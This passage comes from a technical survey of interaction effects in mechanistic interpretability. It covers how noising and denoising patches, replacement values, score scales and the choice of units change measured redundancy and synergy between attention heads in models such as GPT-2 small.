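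Joint ablation would detect a relationship in both of the philosophical examples. If the hiker's survival is scored as 1, removing the boulder leaves the score at 1, removing the ducking lowers it to 0, and removing both leaves it at 1. The interaction is −1, although removing the boulder alone has no effect. An AND gate gives the same sign, but here the boulder is a threat that also triggers the defence against it.

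One reply to Mueller is that a faster search justifies missing a few causes. Mueller answers that models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias the results. Another reply is that effects in neural networks are graded, so ablating a redundant component usually still has a measurable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups tend to replace only part of what a head contributed. If they replace 70% of it, ablating the head still reveals the other 30%. Mueller accepts that effects are graded, but notes that researchers typically apply a threshold to decide what belongs in a circuit, and small effects can fall below it.

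The first argument has more logical than empirical support. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output the same way, their effects often add, so each remains detectable. Chen and colleagues later reported OR gates in GPT-2 small that may be examples of overdetermination, but GPT-2 small is not a large model.

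As a practical remedy, Mueller endorses using noising and denoising together, and also suggests activating normally inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Another remedy, used by Gong and colleagues, is to ablate known heads before searching for backups. They report that ablating the name movers and their backups together does almost twice the damage predicted from the single ablations. But even testing every pair would miss cases where any one of three components can do the job.

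### Why one signed score is not enough

Aghilar and colleagues prove a related result about three-input parity, or three-way XOR, the function described earlier that checks for an odd number of 1s. They define the value of a set of inputs as the average output when those inputs are known and the rest are random bits. This value is 1/2 if any input is random, and the actual output, 0 or 1, if all three are known.

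Take the components-present score for the first two inputs. If the third input is random, this is:

1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0

If the third input is known, it is:

output − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = output − 1/2

This interaction is +1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. Some standard interaction scores, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, exclude third-order effects from the pair scores and give 0, so the relationship doesn't show up. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average over both situations and give +1/4 or −1/4. Under the usual reading, the same mechanism would therefore count as synergy on half the inputs and redundancy on the other half.

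Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with three numbers for each component. They start with its gain, which is the improvement from restoring the component while some set of the others is present, and calculate the gain for every possible set:

- **Uniqueness** is the smallest gain.
- **Redundancy** is the gain when no other component is present, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergy** is the largest gain, minus the gain when no other component is present.

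Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy add up to the largest gain. Each input to the parity function has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2, measured as a reduction in squared error. In the first table's gates, each head in the OR gate has a redundancy of 1, each head in the AND gate has a synergy of 1, and head A in the ADDER gate has a uniqueness of 1, with zeros elsewhere. The heads in a serial chain get the same values as those in the AND gate, so the method still does not distinguish between the two.

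They tested the method on ten heads from the indirect-object circuit, running all 1,024 combinations of intact and ablated heads. For each pair, they defined synergy and redundancy as the largest interaction of each sign in any context. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy, which fits the idea that one passes information to the other. The induction head and the duplicate-token head had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that these heads signal the repeated name by two different routes.

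Other results fit less well. Aghilar and colleagues' averages show more synergy than redundancy among both the name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039), although they predicted that pairs of heads with the same role would be mainly redundant and say that the prediction held. They also report that activation patching barely detects name movers 9.9 and 10.0, but their test covers only the case where one head is restored while the other nine are ablated. A name mover probably can't help much without the S-inhibition heads that direct its attention, so this looks like a case of denoising missing the inputs to an AND gate, and it doesn't show that noising would miss these heads.

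A harmful head can also have high redundancy without duplicating another head. In the earlier example, H cancels half of A's output, which gives it a uniqueness of −2 and a redundancy of 2. The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, the two negative name movers had the highest redundancy, at 3.07 and 2.70. Their uniqueness was strongly negative (−2.02 and −1.53), so they did harm in some contexts. Paired with S-inhibition heads, they had on average 0.877 more redundancy than synergy. This is probably because the S-inhibition heads direct the negative name movers to the right name, and the negative name movers then lower its logit. A researcher should therefore check the sign of the uniqueness before concluding from a high redundancy that one head can replace another.

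Aghilar and colleagues state that their theorem shows an exact failure of signed scores on one function and its close relatives, and does not prove that signed scores always fail. A signed score does separate the OR gate from the AND gate. The three-part profile also depends on the replacement values, and calculating it exactly takes 2ⁿ runs for n components. If researchers sample the combinations instead, they may miss the context in which a component is least useful, and so overestimate its uniqueness.

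### Opposite meanings of "redundancy"

Some authors use "redundancy" for negative interactions, the opposite of its use for backup circuits, where the interaction is positive. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets of particles from high-energy collisions. Ablating two heads in its first layer together lowered the logit difference by 0.732, while the separate effects added up to 2.244, giving an interaction of −1.512. The paper calls this pair strongly redundant. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same label to an interaction of −1.806 between attention heads and MLP components in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model. In both papers, redundancy means that the damage from the two ablations overlaps.

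Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, shows that the same gate can be mostly redundant or mostly synergistic, depending on how often its inputs are on. If each input to an OR gate is on with probability p, a share 1 − p of the inputs' causal power is redundant, meaning that either input alone can change the output, and a share p is synergistic, meaning that both have to change. In an AND gate, the shares are reversed. Ablation usually starts with both components active, which corresponds to p close to 1. An OR gate is then almost entirely synergistic in Jansma's sense, because both components must be ablated to turn off the output, but an ablation researcher would call the same components redundant. Jansma acknowledges that the definition of redundancy is ambiguous and that others have criticised the simple version used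 in the paper.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), interprets the signs differently again. Ablating six heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of ablating them separately, which the paper attributes to the heads compensating for each other. But an ablated head cannot compensate for anything. Dependence between the heads is at least as good an explanation, because six equally important heads in an AND gate or a serial chain would give a ratio of 1/6, or about 0.17.

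Redundancy can also mean that components carry the same information. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads by synergy and redundancy, and reports that disrupting the most redundant group did less damage than disrupting the most synergistic group or a random one. The paper attributes this to the robustness that redundancy provides. Robustness would explain why losing one head does little damage, but if the heads in the group were one another's only backups, disrupting all of them together should do a lot of damage.

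A reader can usually tell which meaning an author intends by looking at the separate and joint effects:

| Meaning of "redundancy" | Separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either component can do the job | Small | Large | Positive |
| The damage overlaps | Large | Little more than the larger separate effect | Negative |
| The components carry the same information | Could be any size | Could be any size | Could have either sign |

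The jet-tagging heads do not fit any of these meanings neatly. Their separate effects add up to 2.244, so at least one head has an effect of 1.122 or more, well above the joint effect of 0.732. Once that head is removed, removing the other improves the model, which overlapping damage cannot explain. The pattern is closer to the example in which G blocks H, where one head does harm once the other is gone.

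## The interaction contained in a single-component patch

The interactions described so far came from ablating two or more components, but patching just one also involves an interaction between that component and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that noising includes this interaction in the component's score, while denoising leaves it out. The two methods therefore measure different quantities, even for the same component and pair of prompts.

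### Four runs with one patched component

The proof uses causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models. The paper gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects their health. In a network, the treatment is a change of prompt and the mediator is a component. Medical researchers have to estimate these effects because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A network is easier to study because a researcher can run it on the same prompt under any intervention.

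Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted prompt and M for the component. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the score when the model runs on the clean prompt with the component's activation from the corrupted one. The scores in this example are invented:

| Run | Prompt | Component's activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean | 4.0 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | Clean | Corrupted | 1.0 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | Corrupted | Clean | 0.5 |
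| Y(a′) | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.0 |

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from corrupting the component in a clean run. Noising measures this quantity, which is the ablation effect Δ(M) when the replacement comes from the corrupted prompt:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from restoring the component in a corrupted run, which is what denoising measures:

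PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 0.5 − 0.0 = 0.5

The mediated interaction (INT) combines all four runs:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′) = 4.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.0 = 2.5

Adding PIE and INT cancels Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′), leaving Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). So NIE = PIE + INT for any network and any score. In the example, restoring the component in a corrupted run raises the score by 0.5. The other 2.5 appears only when the rest of the model is also processing the clean prompt. A negative INT would mean the component matters less in the clean run than in the corrupted one.

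INT can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease, but neither has any effect without the other. Denoising the protein would give an effect of zero, while noising it would give an effect equal to the drug's full benefit.

The full difference between the clean and corrupted runs also includes a pure direct effect (PDE), which is the effect of the rest of the model while the component stays corrupted. In the example, 4.0 = 0.5 (PIE) + 1.0 (PDE) + 2.5 (INT). The arithmetic doesn't determine whether INT belongs to the indirect or the direct effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes both assignments, using terms that go back to Robins and Greenland. Noising in effect assigns INT to the component.

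Calling denoising the "pure" measurement also assumes that the corrupted prompt is the baseline. If the clean prompt is the baseline instead, noising is the pure measurement (with its sign reversed), because the patched activation is then the only change from the baseline. Noising and denoising therefore measure the same component's effect in two different states of the model, and noising is not a contaminated version of denoising.

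Papers name these quantities differently. Vig and colleagues follow Judea Pearl's original definition and use "natural indirect effect" for the denoising quantity, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the noising quantity.

INT also differs from I(A,B), the interaction between two ablated components. INT is the interaction between the patched component and everything that bypasses it, and its sign convention is the opposite of I(A,B)'s, so a positive INT corresponds to a subadditive pair.

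### The bypass and the curvature formula

Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because its output is only one term in the residual stream. An MLP layer's bypass is the stream entering the layer, and an attention head's bypass also includes the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Patching a component changes its term but not the bypass, and later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the two.

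Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how INT depends on that nonlinearity:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H̄ is an average of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the score curves as the stream changes. The average covers the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs.

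Suppose the stream is a single number and the score is its square. The component contributes 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, while the bypass contributes 3 and 1. The clean run scores (3 + 2)² = 25, each of the two patched runs scores 9, and the corrupted run scores 1. INT is therefore 25 − 9 − 9 + 1 = 8. The second derivative of a square is always 2, so the formula also gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

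The derivation starts by moving the component gradually from its corrupted value to its clean one. Adding up the slope of the score along the way gives the PIE if the bypass is corrupted and the NIE if the bypass is clean. Their difference is the change in slope caused by the bypass, added up over the whole movement, and a change in slope is a second derivative. Unlike the four-run definition of INT, this derivation requires the later layers to be smooth, as the usual functions in current language models are.

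INT is zero under any of these conditions:

- The component's output is the same on both prompts.
- The bypass is the same on both prompts.
- The two changes have additive effects on the score. This includes the case where the later layers are affine (a linear function plus a constant) over the relevant range.

INT can also be zero because positive and negative curvature cancel, so a zero does not prove that the later layers are affine.

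The formula limits the size of INT to the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. Similar prompts should therefore give a small INT. To check this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

### How much the two rankings differ

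Researchers often use patching scores to rank components and keep the highest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by NIE and by PIE, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
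| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect-object task, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year to complete a range | 0.513 |
| Indirect-object task, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The order fits the curvature result, since the prompts in the top two rows differ least. In larger models, the correlation fell to 0.15 on the indirect-object task (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 on the year task (GPT-2 XL). In line with the curvature result, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploratory work, partly because these make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

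The formula also helps explain an early result that seemed to show interaction was unimportant. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect for attention heads in GPT-2, which they considered surprising in such a nonlinear model. Their corruption changed a single pronoun, such as "she" to "he", so the formula predicts a small INT.

Rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order means little, so a low value can exaggerate the disagreement between noising and denoising. The scores of individual components are better evidence. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patching on 71 prompt pairs. The attention layer with the largest effect had a noising score of about 0.56 and a much lower denoising score, and the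 paper concludes that this layer is more necessary than sufficient. If both scores are on the same scale, the gap between them is INT.

### Compiled models and benchmarks

A method for finding circuits is hard to test when nobody knows the true circuit. One solution is to build a model from a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that translates short, readable programs, such as one that sorts a list of numbers, into transformer weights.

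These compiled models contain very little interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated INT for 129 Tracr programs. In 99 of them, INT was smaller than 0.00001 for every component and every pair of prompts. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

This is because the compiler gives each program variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The compiler also leaves out layer normalisation, which in an ordinary transformer makes each component's effect depend on the rest of the stream. INT can be nonzero only if some operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for instance by comparing two counts.

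Noising and denoising give practically the same scores in the 99 programs. A benchmark built on these programs therefore can't test whether a method accounts for interaction. A method that ignores interaction could get a perfect score and then fail on a real language model.

The 129 programs come from the InterpBench repository, but the benchmark consists of 86 different models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object to compiled models because most of the weights are zero and no features share dimensions. They therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits, 85 taken from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary models.

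However, more realistic weights may not produce more realistic interactions. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until patching any component in the circuit gave the same answer as the corresponding patch to the compiled program. All four runs in the definition of INT are either unpatched or patched in this way. The trained models should therefore have the same INT as the program when it is measured on final answers, although their logits could still interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues counted INT only in the compiled programs, so this remains a prediction.

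*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on four ordinary language models, including GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Their interactions arose in training, but their true circuits are unknown, so the benchmark scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to implement a known indirect-object circuit, and it is the only model in which the benchmark can check whether a method has found the right connections. For now, researchers have to choose between benchmarks with known circuits and benchmarks with realistic interactions.

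### Three patterns in the indirect-object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. In each pair, the corrupted prompt used the same template as the clean one, with three new names. Wang and colleagues originally ablated heads by inserting average activations. No prompt produces these averages, so they cannot be used to calculate PIE or INT.

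The name mover 9.9 (written L9H9 in the paper) shows how much INT can matter. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest PIE of any head. Corrupting its output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. INT makes up the difference:

NIE = 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

The head therefore ranks first by PIE and twelfth by NIE. Another name mover, 9.6, falls from second to 142nd. Its NIE is negative, so it would appear harmful from noising alone.

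| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
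| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pattern in the first three rows backup compensation. INT is negative, so the head contributes less when the rest of the circuit is processing the clean prompt. All three name movers and five of the eight backup name movers show this pattern. But a negative INT doesn't establish that other heads are taking over, because any later function that levels off as its input grows would also produce one.

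The induction, duplicate-token, previous-token and S-inhibition heads show a context-specific pattern, with a positive INT and a PIE near zero. These heads help identify which name to avoid. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring one of these heads there may redirect the name movers' attention, but the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

The negative name movers have a harmful pattern, with a negative PIE and a positive INT. They push the logit difference down in both states of the model, but by less in the clean run. INT is positive in the context-specific pattern too, so a reader also needs the PIE to tell the two patterns apart.

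The boundaries are not sharp. Duplicate-token head 0.1 has a positive NIE, but its PIE of −0.142 and INT of +0.322 have the signs of a harmful head. The effects also vary a lot across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Whether to remove the interaction or report it

Removing INT seems sensible if the aim is to describe what each component does by itself, and the easiest way is to rank heads by PIE. This puts the three name movers at the top but drops eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads from the top 26, the size of the published circuit. Ranking by NIE keeps all nine, but it moves name mover 9.6 almost to the bottom, and the four backups that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

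A researcher could instead choose prompts so similar that INT nearly disappears. On the indirect-object task, swapping the two names has this effect, but all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 by NIE. Their contribution consists almost entirely of INT, so any method that removes INT also removes the evidence for these heads.

Epidemiologists have faced the same choice. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues that mediated interaction should not be treated as a nuisance, because it can correspond to a real biological process. In one simplified example, acid reflux causes reversible inflammation of the oesophagus, which leads to cancer only if the reflux continues, so the effect is entirely interaction. Radiation, by contrast, can permanently damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility long after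 the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. An induction head is more like the inflammation, since its output matters only while the rest of the model is processing the same prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also favour reporting INT, and the evidence from GPT-2 small supports them. It requires few extra runs. Scoring all 144 heads by NIE takes 146 runs per prompt pair, and adding PIE and INT brings this to 290. Testing every pair of heads would take another 10,296. The main limitation is that INT is a single total for the component and everything that bypasses it, so it can flag a head whose score depends on the state of the model but can't identify which other heads are responsible.

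Reporting both scores may be more useful than merging them into one. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, trained a program to choose sets of heads in three language models. The researchers scored the sets by NIE alone, by the sum of NIE and PIE, or by a "soft minimum" that is high only when both are high. NIE alone worked at least as well as either combination. This does not show that single-head NIE rankings are reliable, because the program patched many heads together and could therefore detect redundancy.

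They also tried to correct the NIE by holding some later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate for the patch. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the correction raised the name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backup name movers' score from 0.74 to 0.60. But when the program held every eligible later head fixed during training, the circuits it found in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B were worse on all three of the study's measures. In Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits were more specific to the task, but removing them did less damage and they reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

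## How replacement values, output scales and choice of units change the result

Two researchers can do the four-run experiment on the same pair of components in the same model and get interactions with opposite signs. The result depends on four choices, each of which can create or remove an interaction: what replaces each component's output, the scale of the score, what counts as one component, and which prompts and replacement samples are averaged.

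### Replacement values

Suppose the score is A's output multiplied by B's, and both components output 2 on some prompt. The intact score is 4.

| Replacement for A, for B | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3, 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When A's and B's outputs are multiplied, the interaction is the negative of the change in A's output times the change in B's. It is therefore negative when both replacements are higher or both are lower than the original outputs, and positive when one is higher and the other is lower, even though the model is the same in every row.

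Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common replacement values and propose another. They use "resample" only when the replacement comes from a randomly chosen prompt, and "counterfactual ablation" when it comes from a matched prompt.

| Method | Replacement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Also removes anything the component outputs on every prompt, and may be a value it never takes |
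| Mean | The average output over a set of prompts | Keeps what the prompts have in common, and may fall between the values that actually occur |
| Resample | The output on a random prompt | Brings in information about the other prompt |
| Counterfactual | The output on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with new names | Keeps any information the two prompts share |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | Needs fitting, and depends on the task and the loss |

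Li and Janson argue that an ablation does damage in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing adds false information through the replacement value. This false information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can contradict the other components and push later layers into states that never arose in training. Researchers who want to know what a component contributes need to measure only the damage from deletion.

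Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, is meant to minimize spoofing. If a replacement is instead drawn at random, independently of the prompt, its expected loss is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from such methods to spoofing. On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, they found that for the median component, the optimal-ablation effect was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resample effect and 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect. By this reckoning, spoofing accounts for about nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect for the median component on this task.

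When researchers use optimal ablation to measure an interaction, they must decide whether to refit the constants for the joint ablation, because the constants that work best when A and B are ablated separately may not be the best pair when both are ablated. Refitting can only lower the joint loss, so it makes the measured interaction smaller or more negative. Researchers should report whether they refitted the constants.

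Circuit scores also depend on how the ablation is done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that this circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablated everything else. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specification, also lowered the score, while ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it. One combination of settings gave a median well above 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. Miller and colleagues did not measure interactions, but interactions are calculated from scores like these, so they are sensitive to the same choices.

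Miller and colleagues also found a case where the replacement value determines whether a connection matters at all. A small Tracr model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so it has no effect and cannot reveal an interaction with anything else. Zero ablation destroys the information and breaks the model. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the IOI circuit, zero ablation also tests whatever makes the model output a name at all, whereas mean ablation leaves that out of the test.

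The choice of replacement value does not always matter this much. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) measured interactions between three groups of heads in the IOI circuit using both mean and zero ablation. Switching between the two changed each interaction by less than 0.2 logits and left their order the same.

### Activations outside the normal range

A replacement value can be normal for one component and still create an abnormal state in combination with the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. If the horizontal coordinate comes from the disc's rightmost point and the vertical coordinate from its topmost point, the combined point lies √2 × r from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural activation. They prove that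 mixing coordinates will eventually produce points outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

Abnormal combinations of outputs can produce an interaction by themselves. Suppose A and B always carry the same yes-or-no signal, and the score falls by 1 whenever they disagree. On a "yes" prompt, replacing either output with one from a "no" prompt lowers the score by 1. Replacing both leaves the score unchanged, because they agree again. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and both drops come from a mismatch that never occurs naturally.

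The result also depends on whether the two replacements come from the same prompt. If half the replacement prompts are "yes" and half are "no", each single ablation lowers the score by 0.5 on average. When both replacements come from one prompt, the score doesn't drop, and the average interaction is −1. When they come from two separate prompts, they mismatch half the time, which lowers the score by 0.5 on average and gives an average interaction of −0.5.

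Erramilli found an artefact of this kind in a Tracr model that stores a true-or-false value in two coordinates, one for true and one for false. In normal operation, exactly one is on. When an ablation set both to zero, the model's output became a worse predictor of the right answer than a constant guess. Erramilli attributes this to the impossible state rather than to a harmful role of the coordinates.

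An abnormal state can also produce the result a researcher expected. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, in which class-A inputs turn on the first or second unit but never the third. They added the difference between the average class-A and class-B activations to class-B inputs. The network switched its answer to A, which seemed to confirm that this difference encodes the class. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the switch happened entirely through the third unit. Moving the activation back into the range spanned by natural class-A activations removed the effect.

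According to Grant and colleagues, an intervention can move an activation outside its normal range without affecting the output, if later layers do not respond to the direction in which it moved. A departure may also be acceptable for showing that an intervention changes behaviour, but not for showing how the model normally produces that behaviour. In tests on real models, three common types of intervention all moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the size of this shift and repeating the intervention in different contexts, since a change that looks harmless in one context can alter the output in another.

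### Logits, probabilities, loss and accuracy

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and two components each contribute 2 to a total margin of 4. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. For accuracy, a tie counts as half right.

| Scale | Intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
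| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| Loss | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.693 | +0.46 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The components are additive in logits and superadditive on the other three scales. Removing one component lowers the probability by 0.101, and removing both lowers it by 0.482, more than twice as much, because the curve relating probability to the logit margin is nearly flat at a margin of 4 and steep near 0.

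Now suppose the rest of the model lowers the margin by 4, so that the intact margin is 0, each single ablation takes it to −2, and the joint ablation takes it to −4. The components still do the same thing. The interaction is still 0 in logits, but it becomes −0.28 in probability and −0.5 in accuracy, because those scores have less room to fall. In loss it remains +0.46. The same four runs can give a negative, zero or positive interaction depending on the scale.

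The right scale depends on the question. For predicting how often a model will fail, it matters that ablating both components is much worse than the single ablations suggest. But an interaction that appears only in probability is not evidence that one component reads from the other or can replace it. Logit difference is usually a better starting point for questions about mechanism because it is close to linear in the residual stream.

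Measures of how far the output has moved, such as KL divergence, also produce artefacts because they ignore the direction of the change. Suppose A adds 2 to the margin, B subtracts 2, and the intact margin is 0. Ablating either one gives a KL divergence of 0.43, and ablating both gives 0 because the margin returns to its original value. The interaction is −0.87, although the components are additive in logits. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores each weight separately for "effectiveness", the size of its effect on the output, and "helpfulness", the change in loss when it is removed. Some weights had a large effect on the output but made the predictions worse.

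Accuracy cannot fall below zero or rise above 100%, which limits the effects that ablation can show. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of roughly 5 to 10 attention heads in reasoning models. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing heads associated with trivia questions reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. The intact model had scored 66.2 on one of these benchmarks, a set of AMC mathematics problems, and removing a different group of heads lowered that score to 53.0. Park and colleagues did not remove both groups together, but doing so could not have lowered the score by more than 66.2 points. The separate reductions add up to 79.4 points, so the interaction would have to be −13.2 or lower, regardless of how the two groups are related.

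If ablating B reverses the direction of A's effect, the interaction remains under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order, because no such change can turn a rise into a fall. In the SmolLM2 example described earlier, removing weight row 749 slightly raises the loss in the intact model but greatly lowers it once row 161 is gone. When the direction does not reverse, a suitable choice of scale may remove the interaction.

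### What counts as one component

Merging components also removes the interactions between them from the measurement. If two heads are each other's backups, treating them as separate components gives a positive interaction, but treating them as one unit gives a single large effect, even though the heads still depend on each other.

Erramilli demonstrated this with Tracr models that detect the symbol A followed immediately by B. The compiler labels the model's internal variables, so the same computation can be described using two different sets of variables. One set included the finished "A then B" detector, while the other contained only the detector's inputs, which record the previous and current symbols. Erramilli fitted additive models to each set, using every possible sequence of a fixed length.

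An additive model predicted the output perfectly when the finished detector was one of the units. When the units were only the inputs, it explained about half the variance in the detector. Adding products of pairs of inputs raised this to 100%, and the fitting procedure selected the correct product, "previous symbol is A" times "current symbol is B".

With three equally common symbols, the detector is on with probability 1/9, so its variance is 8/81. Each input alone accounts for 2/81, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 4/81, which is half the total. With only two symbols, the additive share would be two thirds. The apparent importance of an interaction therefore depends on how often each input value occurs, even when the program is the same.

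Erramilli checked that the model used the detector by deleting it just before the output and inserting a reconstruction built from the inputs. The additive reconstruction restored an R² (the share of variance explained) of only about 0.55, while the version with pair terms restored the full 1.00. This check matters because a good overall fit can be misleading. In one model, the additive version reproduced the detector's coordinates with an R² of 0.93, mostly by getting the common "not detected" case right.

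Even a change of axes can remove an interaction. Suppose the score is again xy, where x and y are the activations of two neurons. Define s = (x + y)/2 and d = (x − y)/2. Then xy = s² − d², so the effects of ablating s and d add exactly, even though x and y interact. Both pairs describe the same activations, so a researcher needs some other reason to prefer one.

### Superposition and the dispute over neurons

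The usual reason for preferring directions to neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. A neuron would then take part in several unrelated features, and ablating it would damage all of them. An interaction between two neurons could come from any of the features they share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how this concern led researchers to study features instead. They often find features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

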